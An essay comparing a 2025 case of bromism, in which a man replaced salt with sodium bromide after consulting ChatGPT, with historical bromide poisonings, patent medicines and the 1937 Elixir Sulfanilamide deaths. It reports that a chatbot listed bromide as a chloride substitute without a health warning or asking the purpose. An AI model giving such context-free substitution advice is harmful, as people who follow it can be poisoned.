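# Chemical and dietary advice from chatbots, compared with past poisonings caused by medical advice

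## What the comparison covers, and the terms it needs

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who, after consulting the chatbot ChatGPT, replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide he bought online. Three months later he came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors diagnosed bromism, a slow poisoning by bromide that can cause confusion, hallucinations, unsteadiness and skin eruptions. He recovered over a three-week stay. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so its exact wording is unknown.

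The diagnosis, bromism, was an old one. Bromide salts were once common sedatives, which physicians prescribed and shops sold over the counter. Eichenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that bromism may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. Comparing the new case with the old ones raises the questions of how such advice arises, why people believe it, and what would stop it.

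The two sides differ enormously in scale, since bromism once put many people in hospital and the 2025 report concerns one man. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. A single poisoning among that many users isn't enough to estimate a rate of harm, but it does show that such a poisoning can happen, and roughly how.

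### Iatrogenic poisoning, and how far the word stretches

"Iatrogenic" comes from the Greek for healer, and an iatrogenic poisoning is one caused by medical treatment or advice. It can happen without a mistake, since even a correctly chosen drug can poison a patient. Writers disagree about whose actions count. Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle (2023), in *Patient Safety and the Question of Dignitary Harms*, define iatrogenic harm as harm that results from medical actions or inactions rather than from the patient's underlying condition. Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists, applies the word to physicians, surgeons and other caregivers, and adds that a treatment nobody prescribed does not usually qualify. *Iatrogenic risks and maternal health* uses the term more broadly, to include advice, pharmacists and complementary medicine.

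A chatbot is not a clinician, since it holds no licence and has no patients. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism' syndrome*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In the strict sense, the man's poisoning was not iatrogenic, because nobody prescribed him sodium bromide. The term applies to chatbots only by extension, as it does to many sellers of patent medicines, the branded remedies that companies sold directly to the public, often without disclosing the ingredients.

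Mitchell and colleagues discuss borderline cases that help show whether this extension is reasonable. In one, a software bug leads a surgical team to operate on the wrong part of the body. In another, a laundry contractor washes hospital linen badly and an infection spreads through a ward. They find it plausible to call both harms iatrogenic, since health care depends on many people and systems besides clinicians. But they note that hospitals also depend on the tax system and the water cycle, and that the term would be useless if it covered failures in those too. They therefore consider how close the cause is to the core work of health care, and whether an institution could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

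A general-purpose chatbot fits badly on closeness. *What are the unintended patient safety consequences of healthcare technologies?* notes that researchers already use the term "e-iatrogenesis" for the risks of digital technology, but the technologies it covers are introduced by healthcare organisations themselves. The fit on closeness is improving, since in January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which draws on users' medical records. The fit on foresight is much better, because a company with hundreds of millions of health users can expect some of them to act on what they read.

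The choice of word also affects who gets counted. America's Poison Centers, the association of US telephone services that advise on poisonings, keeps a category for "unintentional therapeutic errors". *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* gives the 2024 total as 361,402 reported exposures, 46 of them fatal. The definition requires a departure from a proper regimen, such as a wrong dose or substance. The man with bromism does not fit it well, because he had no proper regimen to depart from and seems to have followed his own plan as he intended.

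### Dose, time and chemical resemblance

A basic rule of toxicology, which goes back some 500 years to the physician Paracelsus, is that the dose makes the poison. Duffus and Worth note in *The Science of Chemical Safety* that paracetamol relieves pain at the prescribed dose but can kill at ten times that amount, and that people have died from drinking too much pure water. Dose here includes how much is taken, how often and for how long, as in the Virginia Department of Health's *Toxicology Explained*, so both "a teaspoon" and "for three months" describe part of the dose.

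Acute poisoning follows a single large exposure, usually within minutes or hours. Chronic poisoning follows repeated exposures, each of which may be too small to do noticeable harm alone. CCOHS's *What Makes Chemicals Poisonous*, a fact sheet from Canada's occupational health centre, describes two ways this happens. Fluoride in large repeated doses builds up in the bones. The solvent n-hexane does not build up, but one of its breakdown products attacks nerve cells that the body cannot easily replace, so the damage accumulates. The fact sheet adds that a substance's acute toxicity does not usually predict its chronic toxicity. For someone experimenting at home, feeling well after two days is therefore poor evidence that ninety days of exposure would be safe.

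*Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, found that bromide has low acute toxicity in animals. But when rats ate ammonium bromide for 13 weeks, all but the lowest dose caused signs such as limpness and a weak grip, starting around the eighth week. Humans take roughly twelve days to clear half of a dose, so bromide builds up in the body when eaten daily.

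The effects of bromide still depend on the dose. Women who took 9 milligrams of bromide per kilogram of body weight every day for twelve weeks showed slight changes in brain-wave recordings, but their thyroid hormones stayed within normal limits. For a person weighing 60 kilograms, that dose is about 0.7 grams of sodium bromide a day. Bennekou and colleagues set a far lower tolerable daily intake of 0.4 milligrams of bromide per kilogram, which one gram of sodium bromide would exceed about thirtyfold in the same person. They set that limit cautiously, to protect the developing brain, and exceeding it does not necessarily mean a person has bromism.

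Bromide's harm begins with its resemblance to chloride, the other half of table salt. That resemblance is also why someone might expect it to be safe. The two elements are neighbours in the periodic table, their ions carry the same charge, and both form sodium salts that dissolve readily in water. Outside the body, one can often replace the other. Rat studies show that bromide replaces chloride one for one in the fluid outside the cells, with the total staying constant. The kidney reabsorbs both ions by the same route, and they compete for it. Bromide therefore travels and persists in the body much as chloride does, but it can't perform all of chloride's functions. It enters the brain, where it impairs transport across cell membranes and damages cells in the cerebellum, the region that coordinates movement, according to reports collected in *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus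 mimicking Wernicke's encephalopathy*. In the thyroid, it competes with iodide, which the gland needs to make its hormones.

A mistaken substitution is the replacement of one substance with another because they share a property, when a different property makes the replacement toxic. Replacing table salt with sodium bromide is an example. The less chloride a person eats, the more bromide the kidney retains. Bennekou and colleagues describe a Tibetan mastiff that had done well on potassium bromide for epilepsy until its owner switched to a food with 53% less chloride. The dog began to stagger and fall, and its blood serum contained 2,800 milligrams of bromide per litre. After a 15% cut in the dose, the level returned to its earlier 1,500. Someone who swaps table salt for sodium bromide probably raises their bromide level in two ways, by adding bromide and by removing chloride that would help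 to flush it out. The second effect is uncertain because in one rat experiment the speed of clearance depended on sodium intake, whichever ion came with the sodium, and sodium bromide still supplies sodium.

### What a language model is, and what context means

A language model, the part of a chatbot that writes the answers, is a program that developers train on text to predict what comes next. Training starts with an enormous body of writing, and *Large language models in nephrology* notes that the models' knowledge comes largely from internet text. Given the opening "sodium chloride is ordinary table", the program assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that "salt" becomes more likely. Over many repetitions the model learns a great deal of real chemistry, because knowing chemistry helps it predict chemistry texts, but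 the aim of training is still to predict likely text. *Generative AI and health misinformation* attributes false health answers to this design, which favours plausible text over correct text. The errors it lists include outright fabrication and evidence taken out of context.

A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Preference training, technically called reinforcement learning from human feedback, changes that. Usually, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers can use this method to teach good habits, such as warning about dangerous substances, but it is limited by the raters' judgement. A rater with no knowledge of toxicology may reasonably prefer a tidy list of chloride substitutes to a vague reply.

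Someone who uses a search engine to find a replacement for chloride gets a list of pages. A page from a supplier of pool chemicals looks like one, so the reader can see what the information is for. A chatbot composes a single answer, which loses that context unless the chatbot adds it back. The two now overlap, because many chatbots search the web and link to pages, while Google places AI-written summaries in its results. A *Guardian* investigation cited in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* found inaccurate and potentially harmful health information in those summaries. One advantage a chatbot has over a list of links is that it can ask what the question is for. When Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its reply and said that context matters, but it didn't give a specific health warning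 or ask why they wanted to know.

Context here means whatever determines whether an answer is safe: the purpose of the question, the person asking, the dose and the duration. All four matter with bromide. Sodium bromide is an ingredient of some disinfectants. Potassium bromide tablets are still sold in Germany as a medicine for children, at 40 to 70 milligrams per kilogram a day, a dose suitable for a child with severe epilepsy and almost nobody else. Even the safety of water can depend on the person. The *eClinicalMedicine* editorial describes a test of four major chatbots in which the unsafe advice included giving water to infants, and small children are among the known victims of water poisoning.

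Better calibration, meaning a closer match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, would not by itself supply any of this. For example, a model can be rightly certain that bromide replaces chloride in many chemical processes and still leave all of this out.

### Five points of comparison

Poisonings involving a bottled sedative and those involving a chatbot can be compared by asking the same five questions about each: who gave the advice, what information was missing, how soon harm showed, who noticed, and what ended it. One example is an older bromide case, which the psychiatrist Packer, who was involved in it, recounts in *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). An elderly man with diabetes drank Bromo-Seltzer, a remedy that contained bromide until 1975, to settle his stomach, and ended up in hospital seeing ghosts and alien invaders.

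No clinician had advised him to drink the remedy in such quantities. It was a familiar product, and his wife carried a bottle in her purse. Who gave the advice matters partly for blame, but also because advisers differ in what they can do. Unlike a label, a druggist can ask a customer about his kidneys.

Different people held different parts of the missing information in his case. His wife knew he got through six or seven bottles a day. The doctors knew his kidneys worked poorly, but not that he was taking a drug the kidneys have to clear. Buyers of patent medicines often lacked information because the makers kept the ingredients secret. In the 2025 case, the adviser may have lacked it, if ChatGPT had no indication that the question was about food, but nobody can be sure without the conversation.

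The faster a poison acts, the more easily people connect the harm with its cause. A person who swallows something caustic knows at once what hurt them, but someone who becomes confused over weeks has no particular moment to look back to, and may not think of the substance responsible as a medicine or even as unusual. The man in the 2025 case at first told the hospital that he took no medications or supplements.

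That leaves others to detect the bromide, which is hard because common laboratory analysers register it as chloride. The Bromo-Seltzer patient's chloride reading was high on admission, but his doctors put it down to laboratory error while they considered pneumonia, a urinary infection and low blood sugar. They found the cause after Packer asked the patient's wife about his belching and she took out the blue bottle. Even when doctors identify one case, somebody has to collect others before anyone can notice a pattern.

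His own poisoning ended by luck, because the intravenous fluids he received for high blood sugar also washed out the bromide. Eichenberger and colleagues connect the steep decline of bromism as a common illness with regulation, namely the US Food and Drug Administration's removal of bromide between 1975 and 1989. With chatbots, too, how one poisoning ends and how the wider problem ends are separate questions, because a patient can recover by stopping the substance while the same advice continues to reach other people. A chatbot company can change that advice for all its users with one update, without recalling bottles from thousands of shops, provided that somebody has told the company what went wrong.

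## Bromide as an everyday sedative, 1857 to 1989

Doctors first used potassium bromide as a cheap substitute for potassium iodide. Around 1850, the standard reference books described the two salts' effects as much the same, and the French physician Ricord gave bromide to patients with syphilis because it cost less, according to Barr in *Bromide of Potassium* (1875). But experimenters in the 1860s found that bromide lacked iodide's characteristic effects and acted on the nervous system instead.

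In 1857 Sir Charles Locock, Queen Victoria's obstetrician, gave bromide to young women whose seizures came with their periods. Gouveia, Mandigers and Cherubini (2024), in *Bromide*, call it the first effective drug against epilepsy, and doctors had no other until 1912. They soon tried it on any condition that looked like excitement. The neurologist Brown-Séquard recommended 60 to 80 grains (about 4 to 5 grams) a day for sleeplessness and knew of no drawback. Barr, who practised in Virginia, listed hysteria, insomnia, croup, whooping cough, gonorrhoea and an irritable bladder among the complaints it helped, and told his colleagues that the doses should be large. He mentioned only in his last paragraph that several of his own patients had developed memory loss, low spirits or delusions, which generally went away when they stopped taking it.

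Doctors had reasons for this confidence. A single dose of bromide did little harm. *Dangerous Drugs* (1887), an anonymous doctor's article in the journal *The Hospital*, says that "a child may dispense it with safety", then explains how a Fellow of the College of Physicians could kill a patient with it. Bromide also made people feel better quickly, and it seemed mild next to opium. Most doctors believed that the body got rid of it fast. Hodges, in *Some of the Unsuspected Effects of the Bromides* (1896), recalls that his teachers had called it innocuous. He adds that some authorities pointed to patients who had taken large amounts for a long time without obvious harm. Such patients did exist, but others could not count on the same result.

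### What was in print before 1900

*Bromide of Potassium Pushed to Its Full Extent* (*British Medical Journal*, 1869) is one of the clearest early accounts of bromism, written by a patient with epilepsy who began taking about twenty grains a day in June 1867. His minor seizures soon stopped. To make sure, he raised the dose to seventy or eighty grains, "hardly with Dr. M.'s permission and yet not against his orders". He slept heavily and woke not knowing where he was. A page of accounts that used to take him half an hour now took two or three evenings. He also confused words ending in "-tion", and a clerk returned letters in which he had written something like "contraction" instead of "subscription". He went away and stopped taking the drug, and within a week his host told him he looked ten years younger. Afterwards he took twenty to forty grains a day and cut the dose whenever he began confusing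 words again.

*Bromide of Potassium* (1869) repeats a report from Bordeaux of a woman who died, allegedly of the drug, after taking between thirty grains and an ounce a day for about a year. In 1871 an asylum superintendent named Wood warned that small doses that seemed to do very little could suddenly show "cumulative effects". *Some of the Ill Effects of Bromide of Potassium* (1872) summarises his cases, in which patients reeled as if drunk and boastful ones became sullen and tearful.

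Seguin's *The Abuse and Use of Bromides* (1877) gave New York doctors a fuller description. Mild bromism meant weakness, cold hands and feet, drowsiness, slightly slurred speech, bad breath and acne, sometimes after months of moderate doses. Severe bromism could be mistaken for dementia or mania, and could kill. Seguin was particularly unhappy that physicians and druggists so readily suggested "a dose of the bromides" to the many people who had no definite disease but slept badly or had odd sensations in the head. He thought a glass of ale worked faster for much insomnia.

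Seguin thought doctors were justified in deliberately causing bromism only when treating epilepsy. He raised the dose until slight bromism appeared, often kept it at that level for months, and continued bromide for at least three years after the last attack. Doctors at a Swedish epilepsy home took a similar view in 1915. *Institutional care and education*, a history of epilepsy care in Sweden, quotes one of them calling bromism a requirement for the drug to work. A patient with frequent seizures might reasonably accept bromism to control them. People who developed it from taking bromide for overwork had much less to gain from the drug, and their poisoning was usually unintended.

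The warnings continued. *Some Results in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (1893) reports that a doctor named Inglis concluded that routine use of bromides "does serious harm". In 1896 Hodges still thought that most of his profession, and so the public, did not know the dangers. That was 27 years after the patient's letter and almost eighty years before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to remove bromide from sale.

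### How bromide accumulates

The body does not break bromide down, so it excretes it through the kidneys, which reabsorb most of what they filter. The body loses a roughly fixed proportion of its bromide each day, however much it contains. Bennekou and colleagues report that in rats this holds up to very high doses.

The half-life is the time the body needs to clear half of a substance. The proportion that leaves each day is ln 2 divided by the half-life in days, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. With a half-life of 12 days that comes to nearly 6%. Someone who takes the same amount every day therefore gains bromide until 6% of their store equals one day's intake. After that the level stays flat:

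daily intake = amount in the body × ln 2 / half-life

and so

amount in the body = daily intake × half-life / ln 2

Dividing bromide's 12-day half-life by 0.69 gives about 17, so a person who takes the same dose every day eventually carries about 17 days' worth. They reach about a ninth of that level after two days, half after 12, three-quarters after 24, and more than 99% after 90.

The 12-day figure comes from healthy volunteers who swallowed a single dose of sodium bromide, which had an average half-life of 285.6 hours, or 11.9 days. When the same researchers gave bromide by vein, they measured a half-life of 9.4 days, which would lower the multiple from 17 to about 14. A second group measured the volume bromide occupies in the body and the rate at which it leaves, which together imply a half-life of about 11 days. The 12-day figure seems right, give or take a couple of days.

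The formula also predicts bromide levels well over months, which is a harder test. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023) summarises a trial in which volunteers took 4 or 9 milligrams of bromide per kilogram of body weight daily for twelve weeks. Multiplying the daily dose by 17 and dividing by the volume bromide fills, about 0.41 litres per kilogram, predicts roughly 170 and 380 milligrams per litre of serum. The volunteers had 170 to 240 on the lower dose and 340 to 390 on the higher one.

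Potassium bromide is two-thirds bromide by weight. If the patient of 1869 weighed 70 kilograms, twenty grains a day would have brought his bromide level to about 500 milligrams per litre, forty grains to about 1,000 and eighty grains to about 2,100. Rayamajhi and colleagues' own patient, an 82-year-old man who hallucinated and kept falling, had 1,100 on the first test and 1,600 on the second. The letter-writer would have cleared only a third of his bromide in the week it took him to recover, but that was evidently enough to bring him below the level at which he lost his words.

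Nineteenth-century researchers had worked out part of this. *What Happens to All the Bromides?* (1897) describes Laubenheimer's measurements of bromide in the urine and faeces of people with epilepsy. He found that they retained bromide for 14 to 21 days, then excreted about as much as they took. By the formula, they would have been only 55 to 70% of the way to the plateau by then, so either his measurements missed the slow final rise or his patients cleared bromide unusually fast. He also saw one patient lose more chloride than he ate as bromide built up. *The Hospital*, reporting this, suggested that bromism might be partly "chloride starvation".

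In a more modern account, Gouveia and colleagues attribute the sedation to chloride channels in the membranes of nerve cells. Chloride flowing in through these channels makes the cells less active. Bromide passes through more easily than chloride, so it has a stronger effect. If this is right, the calm patients wanted and the stupor they ended up in may be largely the same effect at different levels.

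Because bromide and chloride compete in the kidney, a diet low in chloride lengthens bromide's half-life. When researchers raised the chloride in beagles' food from 0.2% to 1.3%, the half-life fell from 69 days to 24. In rats on a salt-free diet, the kidneys cleared bromide at about an eighth of the normal rate. The human evidence is thinner, but according to the study that measured the 11.9-day half-life, a low-salt diet might lengthen it significantly. If it doubled to 24 days, a person would eventually carry about 35 days' intake instead of 17, and would take twice as long to reach that level.

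### Why doctors and patients missed it

Symptoms often began long after the first dose, on an amount that had seemed perfectly safe. Wood thought the collapse came suddenly, but two other doctors who had reported similar cases disagreed. The formula is consistent with their view, since the bromide level rises smoothly. A patient might still seem to collapse suddenly when he crossed some threshold, or when he lost his appetite and so ate much less salt.

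People who adjusted their own dose also misjudged it because of this slowness. After each increase, the bromide level kept rising for weeks, but they often raised the dose again before it had stopped. Hodges treated a nervous, emaciated woman of 65 with bromide and later had her buy it as crystals, which were cheaper. When it soothed her less, she took more. He estimated that she reached about 150 grains a day, and she then went higher without telling him. Two months after starting, she tried to drown herself in a river. She recovered when she stopped taking bromide.

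Bromide poisoning was also easy to mistake for the illness being treated. People took bromide because they were irritable, low, sleepless or prone to seizures. Bromism made them irritable and low, and it dulled their memory, which doctors expected epilepsy to do anyway. Hodges admits that he used to blame the patient's original condition. Bailey, in *Temporary Insanity, from the Use of Bromide of Potassium* (1870), describes a Black man in Knoxville, Tennessee, who became deranged in the summer of 1867 while taking forty to sixty grains a day. The man's doctor, Boynton, blamed epilepsy, religious enthusiasm and excitement over local politics affecting Black people.

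Boynton did better with a later patient, a 17-year-old boy whose brother, a druggist, had mixed him a bromide medicine for seizures. The seizures fell from five or more a day to one in three weeks, so the family would have had little reason to suspect the medicine. Within a month the boy drove his mother and sister out of the house and ran in circles kicking at people. Boynton recognised bromide as the cause at once. The medicine also contained strychnine, which might explain the kicking, though Bailey thought the dose too small.

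The most serious mistake was to confuse bromism with general paralysis of the insane, a fatal brain disease that doctors later traced to syphilis. According to Seguin, both caused trembling of the face and tongue, vibrating speech, unsteady walking, clumsy hands and a failing memory. But he noted that general paralysis, unlike bromism, often affected the pupils and could leave the patient in good physical health. In one case he cites, from the French physician Voisin, a man with epilepsy had taken 90 to 120 grains of bromide for some months and was violently manic. The asylum staff diagnosed general paralysis. Without bromide, and with what Seguin calls proper treatment, he went home well in thirteen days.

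When doctors misdiagnosed bromide poisoning, more bromide often seemed the obvious treatment. Hodges prescribed ninety grains of sodium bromide a day to a woman whose diarrhoea he took to be nervous. She had already been taking potassium bromide for months, and she got worse after adding larger doses of it to his prescription. Withdrawal symptoms could also make the drug seem necessary. *Dangerous Drugs* describes an army major who had taken bromide for almost two years after returning from India. Whenever he missed a dose, his hands shook and his temper became unbearable. He spent a month in Scotland without medicine, got through some very distressing symptoms and within six months was fit enough to go back to India.

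For decades, the best test for bromide poisoning was to stop the drug and wait a couple of weeks to see whether the patient improved. The test was cheap and fairly reliable, but someone had to suspect bromide before trying it.

### Bromide under a brand name

People took much of their bromide without a doctor's involvement. Packer, in Psychiatric Times, dates Miles Nervine, the Dr Miles Medical Company's remedy for "nerves", to 1884 and Bromo-Seltzer, a hangover and headache remedy, to 1888. Both became household names. The word "bromide" also came to mean a soothing cliché.

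Hodges was already complaining about such products in 1896. He wrote that the proprietary "headache" and "insomnia" cures owed their effect to bromide, and that buyers were slipping into the "bromo" habit almost without knowing it. He blamed doctors for not telling their patients. Later patent medicine laws addressed secret ingredients, but secrecy was only part of the problem, and it hardly applied to Bromo-Seltzer, whose name pointed to the bromide. Its buyers did not know that most of a dose would still be in their bodies a week later.

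By about 1930, Time magazine was reporting that bromide poisoning had become comparatively frequent because many people dosed themselves and many doctors prescribed bromide for nervous patients. It cited two Galveston doctors, Harris and Hauser, who said poisoning began when bromide had displaced 30% of the body's salt. If the chloride and bromide in human serum add up to about 110 millimoles per litre, the figure Bennekou and colleagues give for rats, that threshold would be near 2,600 milligrams of bromide per litre. The patient described by Rayamajhi and colleagues was hallucinating at about half that level, so 30% looks too high to be a safe limit, at least for the old and frail.

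### How many psychiatric patients had bromism

Eichenberger and colleagues cite a figure of up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. Packer gives a range of 1 to 10% and admits that properly documented data are hard to find. Both ranges are vague, and the 8% may not measure what it appears to.

Rayamajhi and colleagues give the same figure, 8%, but as the share of psychiatric patients who had raised bromide in their blood. They cite a 1990 paper by Bowers and Onoroski in *Clinical Chemistry*, a late and second-hand source, as hospitals had been surveying this since at least 1930. People can also have raised bromide without being poisoned, as the volunteers on the higher dose had about sixty times the normal level after twelve weeks but did not have bromism. A survey that counted everybody above normal would have included many patients whose bromide had little to do with their illness.

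Psychosis could also lead to bromide use, since people who were becoming psychotic often took a sedative. *Transitory Schizophrenias Produced by Bromide Intoxication* (1946) separates patients in whom bromide brought on what looked exactly like paranoid schizophrenia from patients who already had schizophrenia, started taking bromide because of their symptoms, and then also became delirious. Both groups were poisoned and would have had high blood tests, but the drug caused the psychosis only in the first.

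The 8% figure is best read as a rough upper limit for the hospitals that looked for bromide, and the share of admissions that bromide caused was probably lower. Even a third of that figure would have meant many avoidable admissions. But admissions leave out people who were merely dull and forgetful at home, like the man who could not balance his accounts, and nobody seems to have counted them.

### What ended it

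The main facts about bromide poisoning were in print by 1877, but their publication did not end the poisonings. Blood tests, newer sedatives and the withdrawal of bromide from sale could have ended them.

*Bromide Intoxication and Quantitative Determination in Serum* (1957) refers to a blood test that had been in use for thirty years, which suggests that hospitals had a workable test by the late 1920s. It let doctors confirm suspected bromism within days, without first stopping the drug. But it helped only patients whose doctors already suspected bromism, and only after the harm had begun. *Bromide Intoxication* (1952) reports that bromism still occurred under medical supervision, partly because doctors overlooked the symptoms and did not realise that bromide could aggravate the complaints they were treating. Hodges had told doctors in Richmond the same thing 56 years earlier.

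Newer drugs probably did more. According to *Highlights in the History of Epilepsy*, phenobarbital, a barbiturate, came into use for epilepsy in 1912 and phenytoin in 1938. Both controlled seizures with less dulling of the mind. Competition took longer to affect the trade in remedies for nerves, judging by how common bromism still was around 1930. The two markets were still connected. The 1952 paper predicted that bromism would rise again because the authorities had just tightened the rules on selling barbiturates, a prediction that makes sense only if many people took whichever sedative they could easily get.

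The FDA issued a first notice on non-prescription daytime sedatives in December 1975, a proposed rule in June 1978 and a final rule in June 1979, according to its *Rulemaking History for OTC Daytime Sedative Drug Products*. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Drug products marketed as over-the-counter (OTC) daytime sedatives* (2013), lists bromides among the ingredients, along with sellers' claims such as relief of "simple nervousness due to common every day overwork and fatigue". According to FindLaw's text of the rule, any product that did not comply and entered interstate trade after 24 December 1979 could face regulatory action. The FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Nighttime Sleep-Aid Drug Products* shows that sleeping aids followed a separate course from the same 1975 notice. That process was slower, which probably explains why Eichenberger and colleagues put the end of the removal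 in 1989. Bromo-Seltzer dropped its bromide in 1975, the year of the first notice.

By then bromism was already much rarer. Rayamajhi and colleagues connect its steep decline with the falling use of bromide drugs since the early twentieth century, which suggests competition from other sedatives, while Eichenberger and colleagues credit the FDA. Neither paper gives yearly case counts, which would settle the question. Still, bromism had not disappeared on its own. *Bromide Abuse* (1974) describes eight patients, most of them housewives and all but one also abusing alcohol, and calls for stricter control of the drugs. The 1957 paper had already called for a ban on sales without a prescription.

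Most countries have banned bromisoval, a sedative that contains bromine, but it is still easy to buy in Japanese drugstores as an ingredient of painkillers. *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke's encephalopathy* describes two Japanese patients with bromism and prolonged seizures, both of whom had a history of using over-the-counter medicines. Safer sedatives have existed for decades, but they have not been enough to prevent such cases while bromisoval remains on sale. Japan is only a rough comparison, and two patients are not many, but the cases fit the most likely explanation for the American decline, which is that most bromide users switched to better drugs and the FDA's rules kept the rest from getting bromide.

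## Patent medicines and mistaken substitutes, 1880s to 1990s

When Miles Nervine and Bromo-Seltzer went on sale in the 1880s, no federal law required American companies to say what was in a medicine, show that it worked or check whether it was safe. Few patent medicines had a patent, because getting one meant publishing the formula. Makers instead registered the name as a trademark and kept the recipe secret, so they could change it without customers knowing.

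The advertising relied on testimonials, printed letters in which named buyers described their recoveries, often with a portrait. Even sincere letters could mislead, because colds, headaches and bad nerves usually pass by themselves, and people feel better just after a spoonful of alcohol or opium. There were also few letters from buyers who got no benefit and none from those who died.

Some of the claims began as laboratory findings. In the mid-nineteenth century the physician Alfred Baring Garrod put a finger bone from a gout patient into a solution of lithium carbonate, and within days the uric acid deposit on the joint had dissolved. Doctors who blamed uric acid for conditions ranging from headaches to diabetes began prescribing lithium. But dissolving uric acid inside a living body would take a toxic amount of lithium (Fountoulakis, 2025, *The Rise of a Legend*). Doctors eventually dropped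 the theory, but by then the public had taken it up, and companies were selling "lithia water" from mineral springs.

*A History of the Pharmacological Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* (López-Muñoz, Shen and colleagues, 2018) quotes advertisements that called Buffalo Lithia Water "the best natural remedy for excess uric acid in blood" and claimed that a rival brand cured rheumatism and dissolved bladder stones. Sellers called these waters harmless, which was mostly true because they contained hardly any lithium. In a federal case against Buffalo Lithia Water in the 1910s, the court found that a person would have to drink at least 150,000 gallons a day to get a therapeutic dose. Lithium tablets were more dangerous. Schioldann, in *History of the Introduction of Lithium into Medicine and Psychiatry*, cites a report of their toxic effects in a Maryland medical journal of 1898–99, and in 1907 *The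 Practitioner* described heart trouble in people who took them continually. The water and the tablets were sold with much the same theory and promises, so shoppers had little chance of guessing that the water was a fraud while the tablets contained an active drug.

The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams attacked the patent medicine trade in "The Great American Fraud", a series that the magazine *Collier's* began printing in October 1905. He estimated that Americans would spend 75 million dollars on patent medicines that year, and he used chemists' analyses to show what the products contained. Peruna, a catarrh remedy, was more than a quarter alcohol. Liquozone, which its makers sold as a germ killer, was about 99% water. He named people who had died after taking headache powders made with acetanilid, a cheap and toxic painkiller. *Collier's* also printed advertising contracts that lapsed if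 the newspaper's state passed a law hostile to patent medicines, so newspapers could lose income if they campaigned successfully for such a law.

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act the following June. It banned false or misleading labels and required sellers to state how much a medicine contained of certain listed substances, including alcohol, opium, morphine, cocaine, heroin, chloral hydrate and acetanilid. Sellers could keep other ingredients secret. Bromo-Seltzer then contained both acetanilid and bromide, but its label had to declare only the acetanilid because bromide was not on the list. The Act did not cover newspaper advertisements. It also required no evidence of safety, so a company could legally sell a poison if the label made no false or misleading claims about it.

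In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about a supposed cancer cure that the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients but not about what it would cure. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which outlawed "false and fraudulent" claims of a cure on the label. The word "fraudulent" meant that prosecutors had to show the seller intended to deceive, so someone who sincerely believed in a worthless remedy had a defence. Neither law addressed companies that made an honest mistake with a dangerous ingredient.

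### A solvent that dissolved the drug

Sulfanilamide was an important early antibacterial drug that doctors had been giving safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The drug dissolves poorly in water, but Harold Watkins, the firm's chief chemist, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial chemical used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell in its laboratory, then sent out 633 shipments under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide.

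The matching property was dissolving power. The company checked only whether the liquid made an acceptable syrup, and ignored what happens to diethylene glycol after someone swallows it. The body turns it into an acid that destroys kidney cells, and the patient stops passing urine. Tasting and smelling the liquid could not have revealed this, but a few animal experiments would have. So would a short search of the medical literature, because several journals had already reported that the chemical damaged kidneys.

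Time's *Fatal Remedy* compared the resulting scare to that of 1930, when Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine that people drank for its alcohol, paralysed thousands. Its makers had also made a mistaken substitution, replacing some of the ginger with a plasticiser that they apparently thought harmless. They used it so that the medicine would still pass the government inspectors' test for the weight of solids.

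The elixir's label listed only sulfanilamide, as EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* notes, and the law did not require more, so doctors knew as little about the other ingredients as their patients did. Most of the people who died had a prescription, according to AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food Drug and Cosmetic Act*. A. S. Calhoun, a country doctor, lost six patients, including one of his best friends. He had used sulfanilamide for years and had no way of knowing that what he called its "newest and most modern form" was a different product.

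Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* records that 105 people died, 71 of them adults. The victims were ill and in great pain for one to three weeks. People across the country drank less than six gallons of the elixir in total, which is under half a pint per death, even including what the survivors drank.

The first shipments went out in early September, and on 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported several deaths to the American Medical Association. The association's chemists found the diethylene glycol and then tested whether it was to blame. They gave rats, rabbits and dogs either pure diethylene glycol, pure sulfanilamide, Massengill's elixir, or an elixir they had mixed themselves from pure ingredients. *The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), a Canadian medical editorial, reports their conclusion that the sulfanilamide played no appreciable part in the poisoning. Their own elixir was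 a useful control because it could not contain any accidental contaminant from Massengill's factory.

Getting the bottles back was harder. The company sent telegrams to more than a thousand salesmen, druggists and doctors, asking them to return the product but not telling them that it killed people. The FDA insisted on a second round of telegrams with the words "may be dangerous to life". It also put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and they went through thousands of order slips. Some druggists had sold the elixir to strangers without a prescription, and one prescription identified the patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old".

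A druggist in Georgia truthfully told an inspector that he had dispensed six ounces to one patient, who was fine. But the gallon he had returned was twelve ounces short, so the inspector listened to local gossip and learned of two other buyers, both dead. The inspectors eventually recovered 234 gallons and a pint out of 240 gallons.

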